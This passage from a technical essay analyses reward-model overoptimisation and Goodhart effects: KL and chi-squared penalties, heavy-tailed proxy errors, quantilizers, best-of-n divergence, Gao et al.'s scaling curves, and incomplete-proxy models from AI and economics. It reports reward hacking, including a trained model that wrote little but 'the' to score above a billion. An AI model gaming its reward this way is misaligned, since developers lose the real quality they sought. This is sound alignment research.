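where the covariance is the one under the current policy. If goal and proxy are positively correlated under the base policy, relaxing the penalty from a very high level always helps at first. The goal then peaks where the covariance reaches zero, so in this model the goal stops rising at the moment M stops predicting G among the options the policy actually picks. The fund head could look for that moment by checking the true quality of a sample of the papers she is currently funding. A check of the papers on her desk at the start would tell her nothing about it.

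The rule also shows what independence buys. If the error is independent of the goal under the base policy, it stays independent under π, because e^(M/β) splits into a factor for G and a factor for ξ. The covariance is then just the variance of G, which can't be negative, so the goal never falls as β shrinks. (Under threshold selection it can, as in the example of the clerical fault.)

### Heavy-tailed scores

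This requires the average of e^(M/β) under the base policy to be finite. If M has a heavy tail, that average is infinite for every β, and there is no best policy. Kwa and colleagues analyzed what can go wrong in that case.

Their Theorem 1 applies to any heavy-tailed distribution with a finite mean. For any target and any ε > 0, there is another distribution whose mean exceeds the target and whose KL divergence from the first is less than ε.

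The proof constructs a new distribution by raising the chance of exceeding a large threshold t to c/t, for some constant c, while keeping the relative probabilities of scores within each side of t the same. For example, if the chance that a score exceeds x is originally 1/x² for x ≥ 1, the original mean is 2. Scores above t average 2t, so with c = 10 they contribute 10/t × 2t = 20 to the new mean, whatever t is.

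| t | Chance of exceeding t before | Chance after | Rise in mean score | KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 | 19.8 | 0.60 |
| 1,000 | 1 in a million | 1 in 100 | 20.0 | 0.08 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in a trillion | 1 in 100,000 | 20.0 | 0.00015 |

The divergence is roughly (c/t) log(1/p), where p is the original probability of such scores. In a heavy-tailed distribution, log(1/p) grows more slowly than t, so the divergence goes to zero as t increases. A higher c raises the mean, and a larger t offsets the added divergence.

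Theorem 3 extends this result to language models. A model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, adding each to the text so far, and the score depends only on the finished text. Kwa and colleagues make high-scoring texts more likely, as in Theorem 1, then show that some rule for choosing the next token produces exactly those probabilities. The divergences at the individual tokens add up to the divergence between the distributions of whole texts, so they are small too.

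What happens to the goal? Theorem 2 covers quantities with light tails. If the divergence is limited, the mean of such a quantity is limited, and as the divergence goes to zero the mean returns to its value under the base policy. Kwa and colleagues prove this with Lagrange multipliers, but a standard inequality gives it more directly. For any s > 0,

E_π[G] ≤ ( KL(π ‖ π₀) + log E₀[e^(sG)] ) / s

where E₀ is the average under the base policy. If G is normal under the base policy with standard deviation σ, the best choice of s shows that π can raise the goal by at most σ√(2·KL). For σ = 1, the policy in the second row of the table raises the goal by at most 0.41, and the one in the last row by at most 0.017, while the score rises by 20 in both.

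Corollary 1 shows that when the goal is light-tailed and errors make the proxy heavy-tailed, there are policies whose divergence goes to zero and whose average score goes to infinity, while the average goal ends up no higher than under the base policy. This result does not assume independence. If the goal has a heavy tail on the low side, applying Theorem 1 to −G shows that some policies with negligible divergence have an arbitrarily low average goal.

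These results show that such policies exist despite the penalty, but not that training will find one. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that maximising the penalised score will increase both the score and the divergence, which may let the goal increase as well. They are more worried about developers who hold the divergence at a fixed value. In that case they expect the goal to end up near its starting level, but they argue for this from a toy model and do not prove it. They have a stronger result for developers who pass the average score through a function with an upper limit before subtracting the divergence. Every near-optimal policy then has a divergence close to zero, and a light-tailed goal gains almost nothing.

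### Light-tailed, independent errors

Theorem 4 gives the encouraging result. If G and ξ are both light-tailed, G has no upper limit, and the distribution of M is continuous, then the average value of the goal under the best policy goes to infinity as β goes to zero.

The theorem as stated omits independence, though Kwa and colleagues say later in the paper that the assumption is needed. The printed proof also looks circular, since its last step assumes that the average goal goes to infinity. With independence, there is a short and better proof. The factor e^(M/β) splits, so G has exactly the distribution it would have had if the engineer had optimised G itself with the same β. As β shrinks, that distribution concentrates on ever higher values of G.

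The tails also have to be lighter than any exponential. If G is standard normal and the errors are exponential with mean 1, the average goal is 1/β for β above 1. At β = 1 the penalised score becomes infinite and there is no best policy, so the average goal never gets past 1. Threshold selection has the same limit with these distributions.

When the goal and the proxy are both normally distributed under the base policy, the gain in the goal at a divergence of K is r·σ√(2K), where r is the correlation between them and σ is the goal's standard deviation, both under that policy. This is a fraction r of the largest gain achievable at that divergence, the same share as when the fund head picks the top-scoring paper.

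### How heavy the tails of reward models are

Kwa and colleagues measured the scores of two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and Starling, which has 7 billion. They gave each model 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and also gave Starling 16,000 texts written by a chatbot. The score distributions looked roughly normal, except that an outlier made Starling's distribution on random tokens ambiguous.

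Random samples give little information about the far tail, so the experiments also included a search for token sequences that Starling scores highly. The best one scored about 2.2, but the logarithm of the chatbot's probability of writing it was about −1,340. A policy that produced it 1% of the time would have a divergence of 13.35 and gain less than 0.03 in average score. Theorem 1 covers the opposite case, where enormous scores are only moderately rare.

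A model with a limited text length has finitely many possible outputs, so its scores have a maximum and can't strictly be heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge this in a footnote and call a reward effectively heavy-tailed if it takes large enough values and a heavy-tailed distribution describes it well over its range. A wider range of scores allows a larger change in the average. If scores span a range of width B, a policy with divergence K from the starting policy can't change the average by more than B√(K/2). At a divergence of 0.00015, this bound is less than 0.1 if the range is 10, and 8.7 million if the range is a billion.

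The range was that wide in one of their experiments, in which they trained a language model with 1 billion parameters on a reward plus a heavy-tailed bonus for the number of times it wrote "the". Answers were limited to 256 tokens, and the training adjusted the penalty to keep the divergence near a target. Partway through, the model wrote reasonable text that used "the" somewhat too often. Later it wrote little except "the" and scored above a billion. They had designed the bonus to cause this, and they say that limiting the size of rewards would have prevented it.

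So the scores of the two reward models show no sign of the heavy tails in Theorem 1. Light-tailed scores suggest that the errors are light-tailed too, but they don't prove it, and a reward model's errors are probably not independent of quality.

### Limits on how much likelier an option can become

The policies in Theorem 1 have a tiny KL divergence but change some probabilities enormously. With t = 1,000, every output that scores above t becomes 10,000 times as likely, and with t = 1,000,000, 10,000,000 times as likely. KL divergence averages the logarithms of these ratios, and these outputs remain too rare to affect the average much. One could instead limit the ratios directly.

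Jessica Taylor proposed this in *Quantilizers* (2016). Instead of taking the top-scoring option, a quantilizer ranks the base policy's options by score, keeps the top share q, and draws one at random in proportion to its probability under the base policy. No option becomes more than 1/q times likelier. For any cost C that is never negative, therefore,

E_π[C] = Σ π(x) C(x) ≤ Σ (π₀(x)/q) C(x) = E₀[C]/q

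The proof assumes nothing about tails, independence or correlation, and C can be a cost that nobody considered when designing the proxy. Suppose one paper in 10,000 is a fraud that would cost the fund 1,000 units. Choosing a paper at random costs 0.1 units on average. Choosing at random from the top 10% by score costs at most 1 unit on average, even if every fraud scores higher than every honest paper.

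A quantilizer also has the highest average score of any policy that satisfies the bound for every possible cost. Such a policy can't make any option more than 1/q times as likely as it is under the starting policy, so it maximizes the average score by raising the top-scoring options to that limit and dropping the rest.

But the guarantee only limits the damage. It does not ensure that the goal improves, and it depends on the base policy being safe. If drawing by lot already costs too much, the bound is even higher, because it divides that cost by q. The bound also weakens as selection gets stricter, so at the top 0.1% it allows an average fraud cost of 100. A quantilizer keeps the options above a threshold, so everything in the previous section about threshold selection also applies to it.

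Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, use a limit between these two, the chi-squared divergence, which is

χ² = E_π[ π(x)/π₀(x) − 1 ]

The χ² divergence averages the probability ratios instead of their logarithms, so very large ratios count heavily. For the policies in the table for Theorem 1, χ² is about 100 at both t = 1,000 and t = 1,000,000, although the KL divergence falls by a factor of more than 500.

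They call a proxy r-correlated if its correlation with the true goal G is r > 0 over the situations and actions that the base policy produces. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for such a proxy achieves less of G than the base policy does. It doesn't count as hacking if G plateaus, or if it rises and then falls but stays above the base policy's level. Maximising −G doesn't count either, because −G isn't positively correlated with G.

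Their Theorem 5.1 gives a lower bound on the goal. Let ΔG and ΔM be the changes in the average goal and the average proxy relative to the base policy, each divided by its standard deviation under the base policy. Then

ΔG ≥ ( ΔM − √((1 − r²) · χ²) ) / r

The proof starts by rescaling G and M to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the base policy. Then M = rG + √(1 − r²)·e, where e also has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 and is uncorrelated with G. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average of e under the new policy is at most √χ². Averaging the equation for M under the new policy and solving for the average of G gives the bound.

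The bound holds for any dependence between goal and error, but it quickly becomes very pessimistic. Here is the case where goal and error are independent and normal, r = 0.99, and the policy is the best one under a KL penalty:

| Rise in proxy | KL | Guaranteed rise in goal | Actual rise in goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.82 | 0.99 |
| 2 | 2.0 | 0.98 | 1.98 |
| 3 | 4.5 | −9.80 | 2.97 |

By the third row the guarantee is useless, although the goal is still rising. The guarantee also requires the fund head to know r, which means checking the true quality of some papers, and it requires the proxy to have finite variance. Without finite variance, the trick in Theorem 1 also works under a chi-squared penalty.

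The theorem doesn't justify the KL penalty in RLHF, because a policy can have a tiny KL divergence and a large χ² divergence. Laidlaw and colleagues write that it does, though they later say that the usual KL objective lacks such a guarantee.

For tasks with many steps, they compare how often two policies visit each situation, as well as what the policies do there. This matters in a simulation of diabetes treatment, where giving slightly less insulin at each step saves money, which the proxy rewards, but gradually takes the patient's glucose far out of the healthy range. Each action differs little from the base policy's, so a penalty on differences between actions stays small.

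The glucose results, in thousands, were −72.6 for the base policy, −599 with no penalty, −73.4 with a KL penalty on actions, and −47.6 with a chi-squared penalty on visits. Training on the true goal gave −43.4. For a chatbot the two kinds of penalty coincide, and there the choice of divergence mattered less. The base policy scored 16.37, training without a penalty 9.16, KL 16.81 and chi-squared 16.94, a difference between the last two that is well within the spread across repeated runs. These figures are for the best penalty strength in each case, which the experimenters picked by looking at the true goal, and a developer can't do that. According to Laidlaw and colleagues, though, the chi-squared penalty also tended to work over a wider range of strengths. (Huang and colleagues had separately proposed the chi-squared divergence for training on human preferences, on mainly theoretical grounds.)

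### How far best-of-n moves a policy

Best-of-n sampling has no β, but each n corresponds to some divergence from the base policy, and researchers use that divergence to compare it with other methods. The usual formula is

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

To derive the KL divergence of best-of-n sampling from the starting policy, we replace each option with its rank, a number u between 0 and 1. The rank of one random draw is uniform. The rank of the best of n draws has density n·u^(n−1), and the average logarithm of that density is log n − (n − 1)/n.

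The formula assumes that no two draws are ever the same. OpenAI called it exact as long as no single output has positive probability. Every output a language model can produce has positive probability, so the condition never strictly holds for language models.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that the formula is an upper bound for models with finitely many outputs. Their counterexample to the claim that it is exact has two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. Selection can at most double the better output's probability, from one half to one, so the divergence never exceeds log 2, or about 0.69. But the formula gives 1.40 at n = 10 and grows without limit as n increases. Similarly, if the fund head draws 1,000 times from 100 papers, putting each one back, the formula gives 5.9, but the true divergence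 can't exceed log 100, or about 4.6.

They also showed when the formula is nearly right. If no output has a probability above δ, the formula overstates the divergence by at most 2n(n − 1)δ. This bound is usually tiny for long answers, because each one is so improbable, but it may not be for short ones. At n = 60,000, the bound is small only if δ is far below one in a billion, and a one-word answer to a simple question is much likelier than that.

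Beirami and colleagues give a more accurate estimate of the divergence and conjecture that it is also an upper bound on average. They have not proved this, but tens of thousands of random numerical trials agree with it. They report that Mroueh (2024) extended the original upper bound to a wider class of models, including ones with continuous outputs, and that Yang and colleagues showed that best-of-n is close to the best possible trade-off between score and divergence when n is large.

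These theorems concern the divergence and the proxy but don't involve G, so they can't show whether a larger n improves G. Best-of-n can select an output only if at least one of the n draws produces it, so no output becomes more than n times as likely as it was under the starting policy, and the quantilizer bound holds with n in place of 1/q. Any stronger guarantee about G requires an assumption about the error.

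### Gao, Schulman and Hilton's curves

In 2022, two years before most of this theory, Gao and colleagues measured how the goal changes as optimisation increases. Because human judgements are expensive, they replaced people with a reward model of 6 billion parameters, which they called the "gold" model, and used its score as G. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to predict the labels. Each smaller model served as a proxy M. They then optimised a language model against the proxy, by best-of-n or by reinforcement learning, and recorded the gold score.

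The gold score usually rose and then fell. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the best of 10 answers by proxy score was "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. The best of 1,000 described a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. The best of 30,000 was about potholes, and the gold score went back up to 0.55. Scores on single questions are noisy, so the curves are averages over many questions.

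Let d = √KL. They fitted one formula for each method, with constants a and b that differ between the two:

- best-of-n: G = d(a − b·d)
- reinforcement learning: G = d(a − b·log d)

In the first formula, the gold score peaks at a²/(4b) when d = a/(2b), and returns to its starting level at four times the KL divergence of the peak. In the second, it returns to its starting level at about 7.4 times the KL divergence of the peak. Under both formulas, the score then keeps falling below that level without limit.

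Gao and colleagues chose both formulas by trying several and keeping those that fitted best, not by deriving them. For reinforcement learning, they rejected one that used log(1 + d), because it extrapolated worse, and a power law, because it needed an extra constant. The formula they kept has an infinite slope at d = 0, and they note that it probably fails there. It must fail there if the gold scores are normal under the base policy, since no policy can then gain more than σ√2·d. Both formulas must also fail at large d, where they fall without limit, because a model with finitely many outputs can't have an average gold score below that of its worst output.

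"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" tested its best-of-n formula beyond the range used to choose it. The paper chose the formula using values of n up to 1,000, a divergence of about 6 nats, and the formula then predicted results well for n up to 60,000, a divergence of about 10 nats. This is good evidence for the formula within the tested range and for the kind of reward model used.

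Larger proxies did better. For best-of-n, both constants changed smoothly with the proxy's size. For reinforcement learning, a single value of *a* worked for all sizes, while *b* fell as size increased. Reward models of every size were hardly better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. A larger language model gained less from optimisation than a smaller one, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence.

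Gao and colleagues found that a stronger KL penalty made training settle at a smaller divergence, but the gold score at any given divergence was the same as without a penalty. Stopping training early would have had the same effect. They warn that this result may depend on their training settings. They also found that reinforcement learning needed much more divergence than best-of-n to achieve the same gain, and they advise against using KL to compare different methods.

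They interpreted the constant a as reflecting the regressional kind of failure in Manheim and Garrabrant's classification, and b as reflecting mostly the extremal kind, where the policy produces answers unlike those the proxy was trained on. This reading is plausible, but their data can't confirm it, because the curves show only averages of G and M, not which outputs caused the fall.

A single bad option with a high score can make average quality fall more steeply than the fitted formula does, as the fund head's fraud shows. Her average quality peaks at a divergence of 1.6 and has fallen to 12 by 6.1. A best-of-n curve with the same peak would not fall back to 50 until 6.3.

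### What later work explains

The formula r·σ√(2K) for normal, independent errors explains the initial rise in proportion to √KL. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, go further and ask how the gain depends on the amount of data behind the proxy. In their model, each possible answer has an independent, normally distributed value with standard deviation σ, and each question makes a random share p of the answers relevant. The engineer has N comparisons between pairs of answers. For any policy with divergence at most K, the goal rises by at most

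σ √( 2 · min{ K, log(1 + 2pN) } )

The limit in K comes from the inequality we used for Theorem 2. The limit in N holds because N comparisons involve at most 2N answers, of which only about 2pN are relevant to the question. The engineer knows nothing about the rest, so she can't do better than the best of those 2pN, and the best of n normal draws grows like the square root of log n. With p = 1, increasing the number of comparisons 500-fold, from 600 to 300,000, raises the ceiling by only 37%, from 3.8σ to 5.2σ.

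Aouad and colleagues also prove that the right comparisons and proxy get within a constant factor of this bound, even when the comparisons are noisy. That proxy is the expected goal given the data, so its average equals the average goal under every policy, and optimising it harder can never lower the goal. The theory therefore gives a plateau. They say that a divergence much above log(pN) risks over-optimisation, but none of their theorems produces the fall that Gao and colleagues measured.

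Their experiment is a larger version of the one from 2022, with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. They trained each proxy on N comparisons, with N between 600 and 300,000, and used it to select among n answers to each of 128 new questions, with n up to 8,192. For each proxy they recorded the highest gold score at any n. For the smallest proxy size, a curve in √(log N) accounted for 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, against 80% for √N and 57% for N.

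A curve in log N accounted for 99.0%, however, and their test found no significant difference between the two curves for that proxy. With noisy labels, log N fitted that proxy slightly better. For the larger proxies, √(log N) fits better when the labels are free of noise. The data therefore show clearly that returns to more comparisons diminish fast, but they are weaker evidence that the theory has the exact form right. The experiments also didn't involve training any policies. Besides best-of-n, they only reweighted existing answers by e^(M/β), so they don't test the 2022 reinforcement-learning formula.

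Other work has also found this fall. Aouad and colleagues cite a 2024 paper by Rafailov and colleagues that found the same rise and fall in methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model. In the chatbot experiment by Laidlaw and colleagues, training without a penalty ended well below the base policy.

Kwa and colleagues attribute the fall to dependence between error and goal. The open reward models they measured looked light-tailed, and with light-tailed errors independent of the goal, the goal should have kept rising. They suggest that answers with very large errors also tend to have features that people dislike. They don't rule out that OpenAI's reward models had heavier tails.

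Dependence seems the likelier explanation, since under a KL penalty independent errors can't lower the goal at all.

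## Goals left out of the measure when resources are limited

A measure's error can depend on the goal because the things the measure leaves out compete with the things it includes for the same money or time. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models this competition. The paper is concerned with designers of AI systems, who can't write down everything they care about, but the mathematics applies to anyone who optimises an incomplete measure. Nothing in the model is random, so its results don't depend on the tails of distributions.

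### A lab with two budgets

In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, the state of the world is a list of L numbers, s₁ to s_L, called attributes. Each stands for something a person values, and the goal G rises with every attribute. Limited resources allow only states with C(s) ≤ 0, where C also rises with every attribute, so increasing any attribute uses up resources. Each attribute has a floor below which it can't fall. The proxy M rises with some of the attributes and ignores the rest. An optimiser changes the state continuously, staying within the resource limit, until M gets arbitrarily close to its highest possible value. The model makes no other assumption about the path the optimiser takes.

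Suppose a lab has £2 million a year to divide between new experiments and checking old results. Let s₁ be the logarithm of the experiments budget in millions, and s₂ the logarithm of the checking budget. The constraint is

e^s₁ + e^s₂ ≤ 2

and the head of the lab wants a high value of G = s₁ + s₂. (In other words, halving either budget is equally bad for her, whatever its size.) The lab starts at (0, 0), with £1 million for each, which is the best possible split. Its funder, however, judges it only by its experiments, so M = s₁. The error is M − G = −s₂, which grows whenever the lab cuts checking.

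If s₂ can fall to −5, the lab can cut checking to about £6,700 and spend the rest on experiments. The proxy gains 0.69 and the goal drops from 0 to −4.31. The result depends heavily on the floor:

| Floor of s₂ | Checking budget left | Final proxy | Final goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | £1 million | 0 | 0 |
| −1 | £368,000 | 0.49 | −0.51 |
| −5 | £6,700 | 0.69 | −4.31 |
| −10 | £45 | 0.69 | −9.31 |

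The lab moves the last £6,700 from checking to experiments, even though the money buys almost no extra experiments, because the funder's measure doesn't count checking.

If the lab had started with £0.5 million for experiments and £1.5 million for checking, the value of the goal would have risen from −0.29 to 0 before falling, so the funder would have seen the measure work at first.

### Why the omitted attributes fall to their floors

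Theorem 1 covers any continuous proxy that omits at least one attribute and increases with each attribute it includes. If the state converges to some s*, every omitted attribute is at its lower bound in s*.

To prove this, suppose an omitted attribute is still above its floor in s*. Lowering it slightly frees resources, because C rises with every attribute, and the optimiser can use them to raise an attribute that M includes. M is then higher than in s*, so the optimiser would not settle at s*.

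Wentworth had to assume that his nail factory started from a Pareto optimum. Here the optimiser reaches one by itself, because it can raise M without cutting anything until spare resources run out. After that, it has to make cuts to raise M further.

Theorem 1 doesn't imply that optimising the proxy does any harm. If the floor of s₂ is 0 and the lab starts with too much checking, optimising the proxy takes the lab to the best split and stops there. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that the final state may be optimal.

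### When the harm has no limit

Theorem 2, which is about how bad the final state can get, assumes that for every value u, the set of states that are within the resource limit and worth at least u is compact (leaving the floors aside). A set is compact if it includes its own boundary and doesn't stretch to infinity in any direction. The set always includes its boundary here because G and C are continuous, so the condition means that if any attribute moves far enough, up or down, the state either exceeds the resource limit or is worth less than u.

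The lab satisfies this condition. No feasible state has either attribute above 0.69, so a feasible state worth at least −4 can't have either attribute below −4.69. All such states therefore fit inside a box.

If the condition holds, then for any u, any proxy of the kind in Theorem 1 and any attribute it omits, a low enough floor for that attribute guarantees that optimisation ends with the goal no higher than u. The proof starts from the state with the highest M among the feasible states where the goal is at least u. Compactness ensures that this state exists. If the floor is low enough, reducing the omitted attribute slightly from there frees resources to increase an included one, which raises M above its value in any feasible state where the goal is at least u. An optimiser that pushes M to its maximum must eventually pass the starting state's M and stay above it, and from then on the goal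 is below u in every state it reaches.

For u = −4, the state with the highest M has an s₂ of about −4.69. With any floor lower than that, the lab ends up below −4.

Under the theorem, any chosen loss has a floor low enough to cause it. Once the floor is fixed, however, the harm is limited, as each row of the table shows. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell write in their introduction that any fixed incomplete proxy eventually makes the person arbitrarily worse off, from any starting state, but this is true only if the omitted attributes can fall without limit. The theorem still gives an exact condition for something that Manheim and Garrabrant described mostly in words, under the heading of extremal failure.

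Now suppose the head of the lab cares only about total spending, so that G = e^s₁ + e^s₂. The lab makes the same cuts as before, but G is 2 at both the start and the end. The compactness condition fails because the lab can cut s₂ to −10 or −1,000 and still have G = 2.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove a converse: if the condition fails, at least one proxy is not guaranteed to cause harm, though others may still do so. Suppose a pound of experiments is worth twice as much as a pound of checking, so that the goal is G = 2e^s₁ + e^s₂, which is 3 at the start. Optimising s₁ helps, raising G to almost 4. Optimising s₂ causes net harm, lowering G to almost 2, but never below 2.

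The difference lies in diminishing returns. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define the sensitivity of an attribute as

(∂G/∂sᵢ) / (∂C/∂sᵢ)

which is how much the goal gains per unit of resources spent on that attribute. They show that the compactness condition holds if each attribute's sensitivity never increases as the attribute grows and eventually tends to zero, along with two more technical requirements. In the original lab, an extra pound of experiments is worth less and less as the experiments budget grows, and the last pounds of checking are worth a great deal. When only total spending counts, every pound is always worth the same.

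### The recommender example

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the theorem with a system that recommends content. The goal is the sum of advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The squares of these four attributes can add up to at most 100, and the proxy includes only the first two attributes. In their plots, the goal rises at first and then falls below its starting value, and the same happens when the proxy includes any other pair. They say this is because the example meets the conditions of Theorem 2.

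The example doesn't quite meet the conditions of Theorem 2. The model needs a constraint that rises with every attribute, but the example squares each attribute, and a square rises only when the number is non-negative. Cutting diversity from 0 to −5 therefore uses up resources instead of freeing them. If the proxy is the sum of revenue and engagement, the system stops with those two at 7.07 and the other two at 0, which puts the goal at 14.1. The best state, with all four at 5, is worth 20. The goal can therefore fall by at most 5.9, however low the floors are, and it rises if it started below 14.1. The plots may well be right for their starting point, but Theorem 2 doesn't explain them.

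One could try to repair the example by replacing s² with s·|s|, so that a negative attribute frees as many resources as a positive one of the same size uses. The constraint then rises with every attribute, but the compactness condition fails. With a floor of −10 for diversity and well-being, the goal ends at 4.5. With a floor of −100 it ends at 0.5, and it never goes below 0. So a constraint that looks quite natural can still limit the harm.

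### Limiting impact and updating the proxy

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell offer two remedies. The first is to stop the optimiser from changing the omitted attributes. If the proxy is the true goal with those attributes held at their current values, proxy and goal are equal in every state the optimiser can reach. Suppose the lab spends £0.5 million on experiments and £1 million on checking, and has £0.5 million left over. With the checking budget frozen, it can only spend the remaining money on experiments, which raises the goal by 0.69. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell concede that it is hard to make a system leave a large and unknown set of things unchanged.

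The second remedy is to update the proxy at regular intervals. This does not help in the worst case, because an optimiser may destroy a huge amount of an omitted attribute for a tiny gain in M, and the only safe response is to switch the optimiser off at once. The analysis therefore assumes an efficient optimiser, which reduces an omitted attribute only as much as the gain in M requires. It also assumes that G is concave and C is convex, which roughly means that each further increase in an attribute adds less to G and uses more resources than the last.

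By Theorem 3, if the proxy includes the attributes with the highest sensitivities, and the rest have strictly lower ones, any small gain in the proxy is also a gain in the goal, because resources move from where they are worth less to where they are worth more. With £0.5 million for experiments and £1.5 million for checking, the goal rises at a rate of 2 per extra million spent on experiments and 0.67 per extra million spent on checking. Moving £100,000 from checking to experiments raises the goal from −0.29 to −0.17. The head of the lab should reward experiments only until the two budgets are equal.

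In general, she can repeat this as long as the optimiser is slow compared with her updates. The guarantee no longer holds once the most sensitive omitted attribute matters as much as the included ones, which may happen before the best state is reached. If she can also freeze attributes, she can include only the most and least sensitive ones at each step, and the state converges to the best one.

Both remedies need information that she was already short of. To choose the proxy in Theorem 3, she has to know how much each attribute currently matters, including those she leaves out. This is realistic if she can notice that checking has become a problem but can't write a complete list of her values in advance. This remedy doesn't help with an attribute she hasn't thought of.

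### How much the assumptions do

A fair objection is that Theorem 1 is nearly built into the model. Because the constraint rises with every attribute, reducing one always frees resources for the others. The optimiser can make any such trade, so it is unsurprising that it cuts the attributes missing from the proxy.

Taking resources from an unmeasured goal doesn't always raise the measure. Suppose a lab divides £2 million between running experiments and maintaining its equipment, and the number of usable results is the product of the two budgets in millions. Someone who maximises usable results will spend £1 million on maintenance, even if nobody has asked for it, because neglected equipment ruins experiments. The head of the lab may value good equipment for its own sake and want more of it, but the optimiser doesn't cut maintenance to the minimum.

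Many of the things people value also tend to rise and fall together. An optimiser with few options may be unable to raise one without raising the others, while a more capable one might find a way to do so. The model starts from the point where the optimiser can already do this. It is therefore weak evidence about any particular AI system, because it can't be used to predict how soon that point comes or whether the designers' proxy improves before then.

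Theorem 2 is less obvious than Theorem 1, since the same cuts cause the lab a loss of 4.31 under one goal and no loss under another. To apply it, the funder needs to ask how far the omitted things can fall and how much the last of them is worth.

### Employees with several tasks

Economists studied the same problem decades earlier, with employees as the optimisers. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) opens with a dispute over whether to pay teachers by their pupils' test scores. Opponents feared that teachers would stop teaching curiosity, creative thinking and good writing in favour of the basic skills in the tests.

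In their model a teacher puts effort t₁ into basic skills, which the school can measure, and t₂ into thinking skills, which it can't. She does some of both without a bonus. Let B₁ and B₂ be the value to the school of an extra unit of each, and let δ be the amount of t₂ that she gives up for each extra unit of t₁. If the measure has no noise, or the teacher doesn't mind risk, the best bonus per unit of t₁ is

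B₁ − δB₂

This is the value of the extra measured effort minus the value of the unmeasured effort it displaces. (In the original, δ is C₁₂/C₂₂, a ratio of second derivatives of the teacher's cost of effort. Noise divides the whole expression by a number greater than 1.)

If both kinds of effort are worth 1 and δ is 0.5, the best bonus is 0.5. If δ is 1, the school should pay no bonus. If thinking skills are worth 2 and δ is 0.75, the formula gives −0.5, a penalty for good scores. A teacher could then earn money by lowering scores, so in practice the school should pay no bonus.

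But δ can be negative. If preparing the basics makes it easier to teach thinking, a bonus for the basics also leads to more teaching of thinking, and the best bonus is greater than B₁. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell rule this case out by assuming attributes always compete.

The extreme case is Holmstrom and Milgrom's Proposition 1, about a builder who remodels a house. The owner can measure whether he finishes on time but not his care and courtesy, and without any care the job is worth nothing to her. How much the builder dislikes the work depends only on his total hours, and he is happy to work up to a certain number of hours without extra pay. The best contract of the form "fixed sum plus a rate times measured performance" then has a rate of zero, even if he doesn't mind risk.

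Suppose the worker is willing to work 40 hours, and the job's value is the square root of the product of the hours he spends on care and the hours he spends on speed. For a fixed wage, he doesn't mind how he divides his time, so he follows the owner's instructions and spends 20 hours on each, which makes the job worth 20. If she adds even a tiny bonus for speed, he spends all his hours on speed and the job is worth 0. A larger bonus makes him work longer, but only on speed, so the job is still worth 0.

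The goal itself falls here and, as in Theorem 1, the unmeasured task goes to its minimum. The drop is sudden because of the assumption that an hour on one task is exactly as tiring as an hour on the other. A builder with some pride in his work would shift his time gradually, and a small bonus might do little damage.

Holmstrom and Milgrom cite fast-food chains as evidence. In the studies they cite, franchisees paid at most 10% of sales in royalties, so they had a strong incentive to sell. Managers of company-owned outlets usually had no explicit incentive tied to sales or profit. Holmstrom and Milgrom argue that a franchisee also owns the long-term value of her outlet, so she won't neglect it to sell more this month, whereas a manager with a large bonus might. The pattern fits their argument, but chains choose which outlets to franchise, so the two groups may differ in other ways that could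 explain it.

They also recommend designing jobs so that one worker does the tasks that are easy to measure and another does the rest. The firm can then give the first worker a strong bonus without drawing effort away from the other tasks. For a single manager, Chaigneau, Edmans and Sahuguet (2026) argue in *The Value of Non-Value-Maximizing Managers* that a firm may do best to appoint someone who personally cares too much about the poorly measured task, because it can then tie his pay strongly to profit without distorting how he divides resources.

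### The angle between goal and measure

Holmstrom and Milgrom mention a related model by George Baker, published in 1992. Baker's *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (2002) describes performance measures by two numbers, distortion and risk. Distortion depends on the angle between the task weights in the goal and those in the measure. Budde's *Performance measure congruity in linear agency models with interactive tasks* (2006) sets out the calculation.

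An employee chooses how much effort to put into each task, and these amounts form a vector a. The goal is G = g·a and the measure is M = w·a, where g and w are vectors of weights. He is paid b for each unit of M, and effort reduces his payoff by ½|a|². This version leaves out noise in the measure, the source of the risk Baker considers. The employee maximises b(w·a) − ½|a|², so he chooses a = bw. He therefore puts effort into tasks in proportion to their weight in the measure, regardless of their weight in the goal.

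The surplus is the goal minus the cost of effort. Pay cancels out, because what one side loses the other gains. Therefore

surplus = b(g·w) − ½b²|w|²

and the best bonus rate is b = (g·w)/|w|². If θ is the angle between g and w, the surplus at that rate is a share cos²θ of what the employer could achieve by directing effort perfectly. Multiplying all the measure's weights by ten changes nothing, since the employer can divide the bonus rate by ten.

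Take two tasks that matter equally, so g = (1, 1), and a measure that includes only the first, so w = (1, 0). The angle is 45 degrees and cos²θ is 0.5. Perfectly directed effort would be (1, 1), with a surplus of 1. The measure gives:

| Bonus rate | Effort | Goal | Cost of effort | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | (1, 0) | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | (2, 0) | 2 | 2 | 0 |
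| 3 | (3, 0) | 3 | 4.5 | −1.5 |

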